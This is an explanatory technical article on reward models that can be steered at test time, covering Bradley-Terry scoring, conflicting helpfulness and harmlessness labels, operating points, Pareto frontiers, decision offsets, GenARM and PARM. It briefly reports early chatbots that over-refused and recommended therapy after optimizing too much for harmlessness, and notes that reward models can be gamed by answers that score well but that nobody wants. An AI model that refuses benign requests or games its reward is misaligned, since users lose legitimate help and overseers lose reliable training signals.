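# Steering reward models at test time: trade-off curves, mixed preference examples and the single operating point of a static model

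## Reward models and objectives that conflict

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's answers in place of a human judge. It takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which should be higher the more likely people are to prefer that response. Companies and researchers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to choose between the models' answers.

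People usually want an answer to be useful, but they also don't want it to help someone build a bomb. A static reward model, whose score depends only on the prompt and the response, learns one balance between such objectives in training and keeps it. Some newer reward models let a user change the balance at test time, meaning after training and without retraining, by supplying numerical weights, a written criterion or a few example preferences. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a model that uses example preferences, Variational In-Context Reward Modeling (ICRM).

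### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from preference pairs. A pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which an annotator has marked as preferred; the literature calls the preferred response "chosen" and the other "rejected". Annotators give no marks out of ten, so developers need a rule that turns a pile of comparisons into scores. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at

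P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap affects the probability, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and a score on its own doesn't show whether a response is acceptable.

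In training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. Training minimizes a loss, which for one pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). For the earlier scores of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the other. The size of the loss's slope equals the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the pairs that a model gets wrong change its parameters most.

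Testing is cruder because it ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. Researchers measure accuracy, which is the share of pairs the model has not seen in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

The formula gives each response one score, regardless of who supplied the comparisons or why they chose as they did. This is harmless as long as their reasons favor the same response.

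### What the scores are for

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists reinforcement learning from human feedback as one of two main uses of reward models. A language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective, given in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024), is to maximise the average reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how far the model's output has drifted from that of a reference model. The penalty is included because a reward model only approximates human preferences, and without it training can find answers that score well but that nobody would want.

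The other use, called best-of-n, needs no further training of the language model. The system generates several answers to the same prompt and returns the one with the highest score.

Developers can also use the scores during generation, by weighing each possible next word according to both a reward model and the language model's probabilities. GenARM, a method that Hong and colleagues discuss, does this and can combine several reward models, each trained for one objective.

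The balance between objectives in a reward model's scores carries over to the chatbot's answers. If the model scores refusals above useful replies to innocent questions, reinforcement learning will train the chatbot to refuse those questions, and best-of-n sampling will select the refusals.

### When one pair has two right answers

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a conflict as a pair of responses that receives different labels when annotators compare it once for each of two objectives.

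*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the prompt asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B gives a full, well-organized answer. Response B is labeled more helpful, and response A is labeled less harmful. A reward model gives each response a single score, so its ranking matches one label and contradicts the other. On a test set containing only such pairs, the model's accuracies on the two labels must add up to 100%, ties aside. For example, a model that is right about safety 70% of the time is right about helpfulness 30% of the time.

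Dai and colleagues separated helpfulness from harmlessness because the tension between them had confused annotators. Their annotators first checked every response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the two responses separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. The team trained one model on each set of labels.

PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that grew out of this line of work, is the usual source of conflicting pairs on safety. Papers often shorten its name to SafeRLHF. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) report in *PKU-SafeRLHF* that the dataset contains 44,600 prompts, 265,000 question-and-answer pairs with safety labels, and 166,800 comparisons. Language models wrote more than three quarters of the prompts, and fairly small Llama-family models wrote the answers. The comparisons include separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness,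 and single choices in which annotators weighed the two against each other.

The two labels on a pair can agree, for instance when one response is both safer and better written, so a researcher who wants to test conflict has to select the pairs where they disagree. The harmlessness label is also relative, and the response annotators chose may only be the less bad of two bad answers. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify 43,452 of the pairs, and it classed 82.2% of the chosen responses as unsafe. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) reports that many harmlessness pairs in its own selection from the dataset instead set a refusal against a clearly unsafe reply. The selections differ, and the 82.2% figure comes from a single automatic judge, so I would not rely on its exact size.

 

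The labels also apply only to the response, not the prompt. An exchange that opens with a harmful request can still count as safe if the reply does not enable the harm (*CourtGuard*, 2026).

Such conflicts also arise outside refusals. Kobalczyk and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for helpfulness and honesty, and kept only the pairs on which the two ratings favour different responses. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared clinicians' choices between two answers with the same clinicians' safety ratings. The chosen answer was rated no safer than the rejected one in 39% to 46% of votes, depending on the aspect of safety, and in 19.8% of votes it was rated no safer on any aspect. These figures include ties, so outright contradictions between preference and safety ratings are rarer.

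Some training methods discard conflicting pairs as noise. Vu and colleagues found that discarding all of them can lose useful information and make the trained language model worse.

### When two kinds of prompt need different behaviour

A chatbot should explain how to kill an enemy in a video game and should decline to explain how to make a bomb. People also call this a conflict between helpfulness and safety, but the prompts are different, and each pair of responses has only one right answer.

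RM-Bench, the benchmark that Liu and colleagues built, has 441 prompts of this sort in its Safety domain, in two subsets:

| Subset | Prompts | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should respond | 157 that sound alarming but are benign | An informative answer from GPT-4o | A refusal from GPT-4o under an over-cautious instruction |
| Should refuse | 284 that are genuinely harmful | A refusal from GPT-4o | A harmful answer from an uncensored Llama model |

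The design follows an earlier benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), which likewise set compliance against refusal and reversed the correct order between its two subsets.

A reward model that can tell harmful prompts from benign ones can score 100% on both subsets at once. A trade-off appears only when the model cannot tell them apart reliably, because a general lean towards refusals then gains points on the bomb question and loses them on the video game one. Existing static models already make this distinction well. The three that Hong and colleagues tabulate score between 90% and 96% on the Safety domain as a whole. This leaves much less room for a trade-off than on the serial-killer pair, where any ranking contradicts one of the labels.

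In Liu and colleagues' "should refuse" subset, the chosen and rejected responses come from different language models, although the benchmark's stated aim was to draw both from the same one. A reward model might therefore get some of these pairs right by detecting GPT-4o's writing rather than the danger. Each response also exists in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which makes nine comparisons per prompt. Liu and colleagues report separate accuracies for comparisons where style favours the chosen response, neither response, or the rejected one. Two papers that average over different comparisons can report different accuracies for the same model.

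HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, also has separate pools of preference pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. A response can be rejected without being dangerous, and Kumar and colleagues' automatic judge rated 87.2% of the rejected responses in the dataset's single-turn conversations as safe.

### Plotting the balance

A reward model's performance on two objectives can be plotted with accuracy on "should respond" on the horizontal axis and accuracy on "should refuse" on the vertical axis, both from 0 to 1. A static model with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.90 is a single dot near the top right corner. This dot is its operating point, the pair of accuracies a model reaches under one setting and one decision rule, normally that the higher score wins.

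An invented steerable model, tried at four settings, gives the points (0.60, 0.98), (0.75, 0.85), (0.80, 0.90) and (0.95, 0.70). These make up its trade-off curve, the set of operating points that a model reaches as someone varies a setting at test time.

The setting at (0.75, 0.85) is a poor choice because (0.80, 0.90) is better on both axes. The other three settings form the steerable model's Pareto frontier. A point is on the frontier if no other available point is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the user can also choose the static model, its point at (0.85, 0.90) replaces (0.80, 0.90) on the frontier, because it is equal on refusals and better on responses.

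Hypervolume condenses a set of points into one number. With two objectives it is an area. Draw a rectangle from the reference point, here the corner (0, 0), to each operating point, and measure the region that the rectangles cover together, counting any overlap once. For the steerable model the region is a staircase with three steps:

0.60 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.70 = 0.873.

The poor setting adds no area because its rectangle lies inside another. A model that was always right on both subsets would cover the whole square and score 1.

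The maximum hypervolume is much lower when the two objectives conflict on every pair. The two accuracies then add up to 1 at every setting, so every point lies on the diagonal from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the area cannot exceed 0.5 however well the model steers. Comparing hypervolumes across datasets therefore requires knowing how the pairs in each were made.

A user moves ICRM along its trade-off curve by changing the example pairs in its input, called demonstrations. This relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. For example, a model given a few English words with their French translations, followed by one more English word, will usually supply the French. Without the examples, it may do something else.

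## Why a static reward model gives one balance between objectives

A static reward model has no counterpart to ICRM's demonstrations. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Hong and colleagues plot three static models as isolated dots beside ICRM's curve, because these models have no mechanism for trading one objective against another at test time. The argument for drawing a dot has three premises:

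1. Training has ended, so the model's parameters no longer change.
2. The model receives only a prompt and a response, and neither tells it which objective to favour.
3. The response with the higher score wins.

A reward model with frozen parameters and no criterion in its input gives a response to a given prompt the same score every time. If the higher score always wins, it also ranks any pair of responses the same way every time. The model therefore has one accuracy on a helpfulness test set and one on a safety test set, and together these make one operating point.

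The conclusion follows, but some of the premises are more secure than others. A released model's parameters stay fixed until its developer retrains it. A static model is, by definition, not given a criterion, though a user can try to work around this by writing example preferences into the prompt. Choosing the response with the higher score is only a convention, and anyone who uses the scores can replace it without changing the model.

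### How the training data set the balance

A static reward model is usually a language model with one small layer added on top. The language model turns the prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and the added layer computes the score as a weighted sum of them. The model has no separate setting for safety that a user could raise. The balance between objectives comes from the comparisons in the training data, so a developer who wants a different balance has to change the data and train again.

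In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons to measure how much the data matter. Anthropic's crowdworkers produced the helpfulness comparisons by asking a chatbot for help and choosing the more helpful of two replies. For the harmlessness comparisons, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful reply, which was then treated as the rejected one. The mixtures ranged from all helpfulness data to all harmlessness data in steps of 10%, and each contained 42,000 comparisons so that only the proportions changed.

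Models trained on only one pool scored far below 50% on the other pool's test set, which is worse than guessing, so they had learned something that was reliably wrong there. Refusals are a likely reason, since "I can't answer that" is a good reply to someone planning a robbery but a bad one to someone who needs help with an essay.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained three models on the public HH-RLHF dataset. They tested helpfulness on ordinary prompts. To test safety, they used jailbreak prompts, which people design to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and checked whether a safe response scored higher than a harmful one.

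| Training data | Helpfulness accuracy | Safe response scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 49.5% | 96.3% |
| Both | 68.2% | 74.9% |

Each of these three training runs gave one operating point. The model trained only on harmlessness data did no better than guessing on helpfulness, whereas the models of Bai and colleagues fell far below 50%, so the size of that effect depends on the set-up.

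The trade-off also depends on model size. Bai and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to the data mixture and did better on both test sets at once. In another experiment, they kept the data fixed and multiplied the loss on harmlessness pairs by a factor λ. Raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for the smallest model (13 million parameters) but only 1.5% for the largest (52 billion). They conjecture that a reward model in effect first classifies the prompt and then scores the response accordingly, and that large models are better at this classification.

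*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* found that under 1% of prompts appear in both HH-RLHF pools, and found no pair whose label flips between them. The prompt therefore usually indicates which criterion the annotators used, so a good enough model can satisfy both. Making the model larger would not help with pairs where the two criteria conflict, like the serial-killer example.

In HH-RLHF, the criterion always matches the kind of prompt. The data therefore contain no dangerous requests that annotators judged purely for helpfulness, and training does not determine how a model should score such cases. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment on this problem with six training sets that differ in how often criterion and prompt match.

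Much recent work on the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness uses small models. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), for example, trains 54 reward models on HH-RLHF, all from the GPT-2 and SmolLM2 families. Bai and colleagues' results on model size suggest that such models overstate the trade-off a large model would face.

Developers now choose the balance deliberately. For the reward model behind *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia built safety pairs in which the rejected response is either an unsafe answer to a harmful prompt or an unnecessary refusal of a safe one. Developers choose the proportion of the two kinds before training, as with the mixture in the 2022 experiment. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) weights the training data more finely so that the reward model suits a chosen target, such as difficult questions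 from experts, but a new target still requires a new training run.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) sorts prompts outside the reward model. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs, and another for safety on responses to 106,000 prompts, with each response labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It then assigned each general query to one of the two models. The balance between helpfulness and safety therefore depends partly on the rule that assigns the queries.

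A chatbot's behavior depends on the prompts used in reinforcement learning as well as on the reward model's operating point. Some of Anthropic's early chatbots recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to reinforcement learning that had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, since a stock refusal earns a high harmlessness score and is easy to learn. They partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning.

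### One score for annotators who disagree

Sometimes the prompt does not show which criterion annotators used. Suppose that 70% of annotators judge a pair by safety, 30% judge it by helpfulness, and the two groups choose different responses. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability that a response is preferred equals the share of annotators who chose it. The reward model therefore learns to score the safe response higher by log(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. With an even split, the two scores would be equal.

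The gap between the scores reflects how the annotators divided, but the higher-score rule ignores its size and picks the safe response every time. On pairs like this one, the rule would always pick the response favored by the majority, even if that majority made up only 51% of the training data. Real pairs differ in how strongly each objective favors one response over the other, so a model's accuracies shift more gradually as the training mixture changes.

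With more than two responses, the fitted reward model ranks them by a voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences annotators' choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who the annotators are or which criterion they had in mind. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to data with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, a small penalty on large scores, and a model flexible enough to give any response any score.

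If we ignore the small penalty, the loss is lowest when each response's average predicted win rate equals its average observed win rate. A higher score raises a response's predicted chance of beating every rival, so the response that wins more often on average must have the higher score.

The Borda count can favor one reply even when a majority prefers another. Suppose annotators rank three replies to a question about mixing medicines: a full answer, a cautious answer and a refusal. The 60% who care about helpfulness rank them in that order. The 40% who care about safety rank the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the full answer last.

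| Reply | Wins against the other two | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 60% against cautious, 60% against refusal | 0.6 |
| Cautious answer | 40% against full, 100% against refusal | 0.7 |
| Refusal | 40% against full, 0% against cautious | 0.2 |

The cautious answer gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the full one. If the developer had left refusals out of the data, the full answer would have won. The balance depends on which responses the developer includes for comparison and on who compares them. Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the helpfulness group falsely ranked the refusal above the cautious answer, the cautious answer's count would drop to 0.4 and the full answer would win.

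A reward model trained on mixed preferences averages how often each response wins comparisons, regardless of how strongly people prefer one response to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly needs the information. If mentioning the grant is worth −1 to 80% of users and +10 to the other 20%, the average benefit is +1.2. But mentioning it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores it below other content.

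If the disagreement is only random noise with the same distribution for every response, the Borda ranking still matches the ranking by average benefit after mixing. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, so there is no general fix for other kinds of disagreement.

Kobalczyk and colleagues show the effect in a simulation where the options are numbers between 0 and 1. Up to 0.5, all users prefer larger numbers. Above 0.5, half the users prefer larger numbers and half prefer smaller ones. The Bradley-Terry model's score was flat above 0.5, which matches neither group's preferences. The groups agree on half of all possible pairs. On the other half, any ranking matches only one group, so no single ranking can average more than 75% accuracy across both groups. Kobalczyk and colleagues report about 75% for the models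 given no information about the user.

A Bradley-Terry model trained on the mixed preferences of two equal groups of users, one choosing by helpfulness and the other by honesty, averaged 50% accuracy across the groups on UltraFeedback pairs where the two objectives favor different responses. The average had to be 50%, because the model's accuracies for the two groups on such pairs always add up to 100%. It therefore doesn't show whether the operating point was (0.5, 0.5) or (0.9, 0.1). The model proposed in the same study, which also reads a few of the user's earlier choices, performs nearly as well as models trained for a single objective.

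### Reversed labels and added demonstrations

In the first of two tests of static models, Hong and colleagues scored three models on SafeRLHF and on HHH-Alignment, a small benchmark of helpful, honest and harmless responses, and then reversed every label so that, for example, the harmful response counted as correct. The three were BTRM, a plain Bradley-Terry model; ArmoRM, which combines several objectives internally; and GRM, which adds a constraint on the network's internal representations.

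| Model | SafeRLHF | SafeRLHF reversed | HHH-Alignment | HHH-Alignment reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM | 87.2% | 12.8% | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| ArmoRM | 88.2% | 11.8% | 91.8% | 8.2% |
| GRM | 89.8% | 10.2% | 88.2% | 11.8% |

Accuracy collapses on the reversed labels because the model's scores stay the same. The model is now wrong exactly where it was right before, so each pair of figures adds up to 100%. The reversed columns confirm that the models are static but contain no further information about them. A user who knew about the reversal could pick the response with the lower score, which would bring BTRM back to 87.2% on SafeRLHF.

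The other test is more informative because its outcome was not certain beforehand. In a later version of the paper, the researchers placed demonstrations before the test prompt for BTRM and GRM, in the format that ICRM uses. N is the number of demonstrations, and the figures are average accuracies on RM-Bench.

| Model | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 8 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM | 70.2% | 69.6% | 68.0% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
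| GRM | 68.2% | 66.2% | 65.8% | 65.7% | 64.9% |

Both models got slightly worse, while ICRM rose from 60.5% with one demonstration to 70.8% with 64. Evidently, adding examples to the prompt is not enough to improve a model that was not trained to use them.

The experiment does not quite show that demonstrations leave a static model's balance unchanged. The scores changed, and an average over chat, safety, code and mathematics cannot show whether the models moved towards refusing or complying. A more direct test would give the static models sets of demonstrations that favour either refusing or complying, and plot the accuracy on each objective. The released models also had no extra training on this format, so the drop may partly be due to the long, unfamiliar input.

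### Changing the decision rule

The main objection to the claim that a static reward model has a single operating point concerns the rule that the higher-scoring response wins. Suppose a frozen reward model scores two responses to each of ten prompts, one that complies and one that refuses. The margin is the score for complying minus the score for refusing.

- On five benign prompts the margins are 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5.
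- On five harmful prompts they are −3, −2, −1, −0.2 and 0.8.

Under the usual rule the system complies whenever the margin is above 0. It wrongly refuses the last benign prompt and wrongly complies with the last harmful one. But whoever runs the system can ask for a different margin:

| Comply if the margin is above | Benign prompts answered | Harmful prompts refused | Operating point |
|---|---|---|---|
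| 0.9 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | (0.6, 1.0) |
| 0 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | (0.8, 0.8) |
| −0.6 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | (1.0, 0.6) |

These three points form a trade-off curve, and the model's parameters and input were the same throughout. Requiring a margin of 0.9 is the same as adding 0.9 to the score of every refusal, so the change also works in best-of-n sampling. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this margin means complying only if the probability that people would prefer the compliant answer is above 0.71. A margin of −0.6 lowers that to 0.35. How accurate these probabilities are depends on the model. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only on helpfulness data gave very accurate probabilities, while models trained on the mixture were slightly underconfident.

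Some thresholds aren't worth using. A threshold of 0.6 gives the operating point (0.6, 0.8), which is worse than (0.8, 0.8), so choosing a good offset requires some labelled prompts of both kinds.

Any classifier with a numerical score works this way. A spam filter gives each email a score, and a lower cutoff catches more spam but loses more genuine mail. Changing the cutoff changes this balance even though the filter's parameters stay frozen, and statisticians plot the results for all cutoffs as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Safety models already come with cutoffs. *BSO* (2026), for instance, uses a model that assigns each response a cost and counts the response as harmless if the cost is zero or less. A stricter user could require a cost below −1.

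Siththaranjan and colleagues experimented with changing the rule for comparing two responses. Their reward model gives each response a distribution of possible scores, while a standard model gives a single number. The distribution is wide when annotators' criteria clash over a response. The obvious rule is to compare the averages of the two distributions. A more cautious rule compares their 1% quantiles, the scores that each response has a 99% chance of exceeding.

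For example, suppose a harmful but useful answer has an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and a refusal has an average of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The harmful answer ranks higher by average score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 1% quantile is about −1.3 for the harmful answer and about 0 for the refusal, so the refusal ranks higher under the cautious rule.

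In one version of the model, trained on both HH-RLHF pools, switching to the cautious rule with the parameters frozen cut the harmful response's win rate on jailbreak prompts from 32.1% to 13.4%. Helpfulness accuracy stayed at 66.2%, two points below that of the standard model trained on the same data. In another version, also with frozen parameters, the harmful response's win rate fell from 30.5% to 20.3%, and helpfulness accuracy fell from 68.4% to 66.4%.

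Choosing randomly between two static models also gives a trade-off curve. If a system uses a model with accuracies (0.6, 1.0) half the time and one with accuracies (1.0, 0.6) the other half, its expected accuracies are (0.8, 0.8). Other proportions give the other points on the straight line between the two models. However, the system may judge the same pair differently on different runs.

A curve of this kind is useful only if it lies high on the plot, because random choice can also produce one. In the HH-RLHF experiment, a random choice between the two single-objective models could match the combined model's helpfulness accuracy of 68.2% by using the helpfulness model about 81% of the time. It would then prefer the safe response on about 57% of jailbreak prompts, against 74.9% for the combined model. Even choosing at random between "always comply" and "always refuse", ignoring the prompt,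 traces a complete line from one corner of the plot to the other as the odds vary.

In reinforcement learning, the chatbot trains on the scores themselves rather than on verdicts about pairs, which leaves even more freedom to adjust the training. Bai and colleagues write that there is "no good reason" to use the raw score as the reward, and suggest that penalizing bad behaviour more heavily might work better. Stretching the low end of the scale in this way leaves every ranking, and therefore the operating point, unchanged, but it changes which behaviour the training encourages.

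### What an offset cannot do

The single operating point depends on both the scorer and its decision rule. A static model gives one balance between objectives if the higher score always wins, which is the rule Hong and colleagues use when they measure accuracy. Where an offset is available, the same model can still make trade-offs at test time.

An offset requires a feature that the system can recognize, and refusals are easy to recognize because they tend to use the same few phrases. Every pair in the Safety domain of RM-Bench contains a refusal and an answer, so an offset would turn each of the three dots in the February plot into a curve.

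An offset would do much less on SafeRLHF. The automatic judge that Kumar and colleagues used classed most of the preferred responses in their selection as unsafe, which suggests that many pairs contain no refusal. In those pairs the offset applies to neither response, so the verdict stays the same. An offset would be even harder to apply to the helpfulness and honesty pairs in UltraFeedback, because a dishonest answer doesn't look different from an honest one.

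An offset also moves every prompt by the same amount. In the worked example, the benign prompt has a margin of −0.5, which is lower than the harmful prompt's margin of −0.2. Any threshold low enough to permit an answer to the benign prompt also permits an answer to the harmful one. Getting both right would require different scores, which would have to come from a different model or one whose scores change with a criterion.

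When an objective has no visible marker, the simplest remedy is to add a second score. A system that scores each response separately for helpfulness and honesty can let the user decide how much each counts.

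## Steering by stated weights or written criteria

A system with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness can combine them using a weight w, between 0 and 1, that the user chooses:

combined score = w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × harmlessness.

Changing w moves the operating point. Suppose response B leads by 2 on helpfulness and response A leads by 3 on harmlessness. B wins if 2w > 3(1 − w), which means w must be above 0.6. If A's lead were only 1, B would win above about 0.33. As w rises, conflicting pairs switch one after another to the more helpful response, while pairs on which the two scores agree never switch. Unlike an offset, a weight can change the verdict on any pair that the two scores rank differently.

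The effect of a weight depends on the scales of the scores. If the helpfulness scores were twice as spread out, B's lead would be 4, and the verdict on the first pair would change at a weight of 0.43. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't guarantee that the two objectives count equally.

### The compromise that no weight selects

Suppose a system has three candidate answers, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness, their combined scores are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the system never picks the third answer, even though it is on the Pareto frontier because neither of the others matches it on both objectives.

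On a plot, the third candidate lies below the straight line that joins the other two, so a weighted sum never selects it. A candidate at (0.6, 0.6) would lie above the line and win for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

Choosing at random between the two extreme answers would give each user either a useless answer or a harmful one, even though the average of (0.5, 0.5) looks better than the compromise.

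A system could also choose a compromise by picking the candidate whose lower score is highest, or by requiring a harmlessness score of at least 0.3 and then maximizing helpfulness. Both rules depend on the absolute level of a score, which Bradley-Terry training does not determine, whereas ranking by a weighted sum depends only on the differences between candidates' scores.

This defect appears only with three or more candidates, as in best-of-n sampling, so accuracy on preference pairs can't reveal it. If each of two responses is better on one objective, each scores higher under some choice of weights.

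### GenARM: combining reward models word by word

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among answers the language model has already written. To steer the model as it writes, a system needs a score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Ordinary reward models score complete responses, so some earlier methods got inaccurate scores by applying them to unfinished ones. Others generated a continuation for every candidate token, which is slow.

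Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, instead gave the reward model the architecture of a language model. It reads the prompt and the text so far, and gives every possible next token a probability. The score of a whole response is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

r(prompt, response) = Σ log π_r(token | prompt, earlier tokens).

Training multiplies this sum by a constant and then applies the Bradley-Terry loss. In principle, the new form doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. Xu and colleagues prove that any reward function can be turned into a log probability by subtracting an amount that depends only on the prompt, which leaves the differences in reward between responses to that prompt unchanged.

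For two objectives, the developer trains two such models separately, one on each set of labels. The chatbot stays frozen. At each step the system multiplies three probabilities for every token and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

P(token) ∝ π_chatbot × π_helpful^(a/β) × π_harmless^(b/β).

Here a and b are the user's weights, and β is the constant that limits drift from the original chatbot. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum.

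As an invented example, suppose the next token must be "Sure" or "Sorry". The chatbot gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the helpfulness model gives 0.8 and 0.2, and the harmlessness model gives 0.1 and 0.9. With β = 1, the weights have this effect:

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness | Chance of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 14% |

Sampling also makes the missed compromise less of a problem. Suppose a system sampled whole responses by the same rule, with equal weights, β = 1 and a chatbot that assigned equal probability to the three candidates. The compromise would have about a 31% chance of being chosen, and the other two about 34% each. The compromise would never be the most likely answer, but it would appear often.

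Xu and colleagues tested GenARM on a 10,000-pair version of PKU-SafeRLHF, with Alpaca-7B as the frozen chatbot. GPT-4 compared the guided chatbot's answers with the unguided chatbot's on 500 prompts, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. GenARM had a better frontier than Rewarded Soups, which trains one chatbot per objective and averages their parameters. Its frontier roughly matched that of reinforcement learning on a weighted reward, which requires a new training run for every choice of weights.

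The experiment also shows that the scales of the coefficients matter. The coefficient on helpfulness fell from 1 to 0 as the one on harmlessness rose from 0 to 5, so the two were not on a common scale.

One test question was how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A chatbot trained only on helpfulness data explained how, and one trained only on harmlessness data refused. With equal coefficients for helpfulness and harmlessness, GenARM advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account.

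Guidance adds one pass through each reward model per token. With a single 7-billion-parameter reward model and a chatbot of the same size, generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds, compared with 130.5 seconds for Transfer-Q, which writes out continuations. The reward model can also be smaller than the chatbot. The 7-billion-parameter reward models successfully guided a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, which the researchers did not have the resources to train.

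### PARM: one reward model that reads the weights

GenARM needs a separate reward model for every objective, and each is trained independently. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with a single token-level model whose parameters depend on the user's weights.

A model with billions of parameters can't store a separate copy for every possible choice of weights. PARM therefore builds on low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune large models cheaply. The original matrix of parameters, θ₀, stays frozen, and training adds a correction made by multiplying a tall, thin matrix B by a short, wide matrix A. PARM inserts a small square matrix W between them:

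θ(α) = θ₀ + s × B × W(α) × A,

where α is the list of weights and s is a fixed scaling factor. In the experiments W contains two blocks of 4 × 4 numbers. One block is the same for all users, and a simple linear function computes the other from α. Changing the balance therefore changes only 16 numbers for each adapted matrix.

The matrix W also makes the correction more flexible. Without it, each column of B combines only with the corresponding row of A, which gives 8 combinations at this size. A full W would allow 64, and the two-block version allows 32. A version without the shared block had a lower hypervolume, 104.4 against 113.4.

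Each step of training has four parts:

1. Draw a list of weights at random, such as 0.7 for harmlessness and 0.3 for helpfulness.
2. Compute the model's parameters for those weights.
3. Measure the Bradley-Terry loss on a batch of pairs for each objective.
4. Add the losses together using the same weights, and adjust A, B and W to reduce the total.

On a conflicting pair, the total loss is lowest when the model gives the harmless response a 70% probability of being preferred. A static model would learn the same probability from annotators who split 70 to 30. In effect, a single PARM training run is meant to cover all the balances that a developer could otherwise get only by retraining on different mixtures of data.

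Step 4 is another weighted sum, so dents in the frontier could again be a problem. A completely flexible model's frontier would have no dents, because the Bradley-Terry loss is convex in the scores, so the loss from averaging two models' scores is never higher than the average of their losses. A small adapter's frontier is not guaranteed to be free of dents.

Lin and colleagues tested PARM on the same safety data and Alpaca chatbot, with 11 choices of weights in steps of 0.1. Two existing reward models scored the guided chatbot's answers, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Each point on the plot is a pair of average scores, so the hypervolumes can't be compared with areas computed from accuracies between 0 and 1.

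The second measure, the mean inner product, multiplies each average score by the user's weight for that objective, adds the results, and averages over all choices of weights. It only partly measures steering, because a method that ignored the weights and always scored (3, 3) would get 3, more than PARM's 2.59.

*UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison and added a successor to PARM. MOD, another baseline, combines the output probabilities of chatbots each trained for one objective.

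| Method | Hypervolume, 2025 | Mean inner product, 2025 | Hypervolume, 2026 | Mean inner product, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.8 | 1.40 | 68.5 | 1.61 |
| MOD | 90.0 | 2.15 | 88.7 | 2.36 |
| GenARM | 99.3 | 0.80 | 97.7 | 1.78 |
| PARM | 113.4 | 2.59 | 109.0 | 2.75 |
| UniARM | not tested | not tested | 129.2 | 3.58 |

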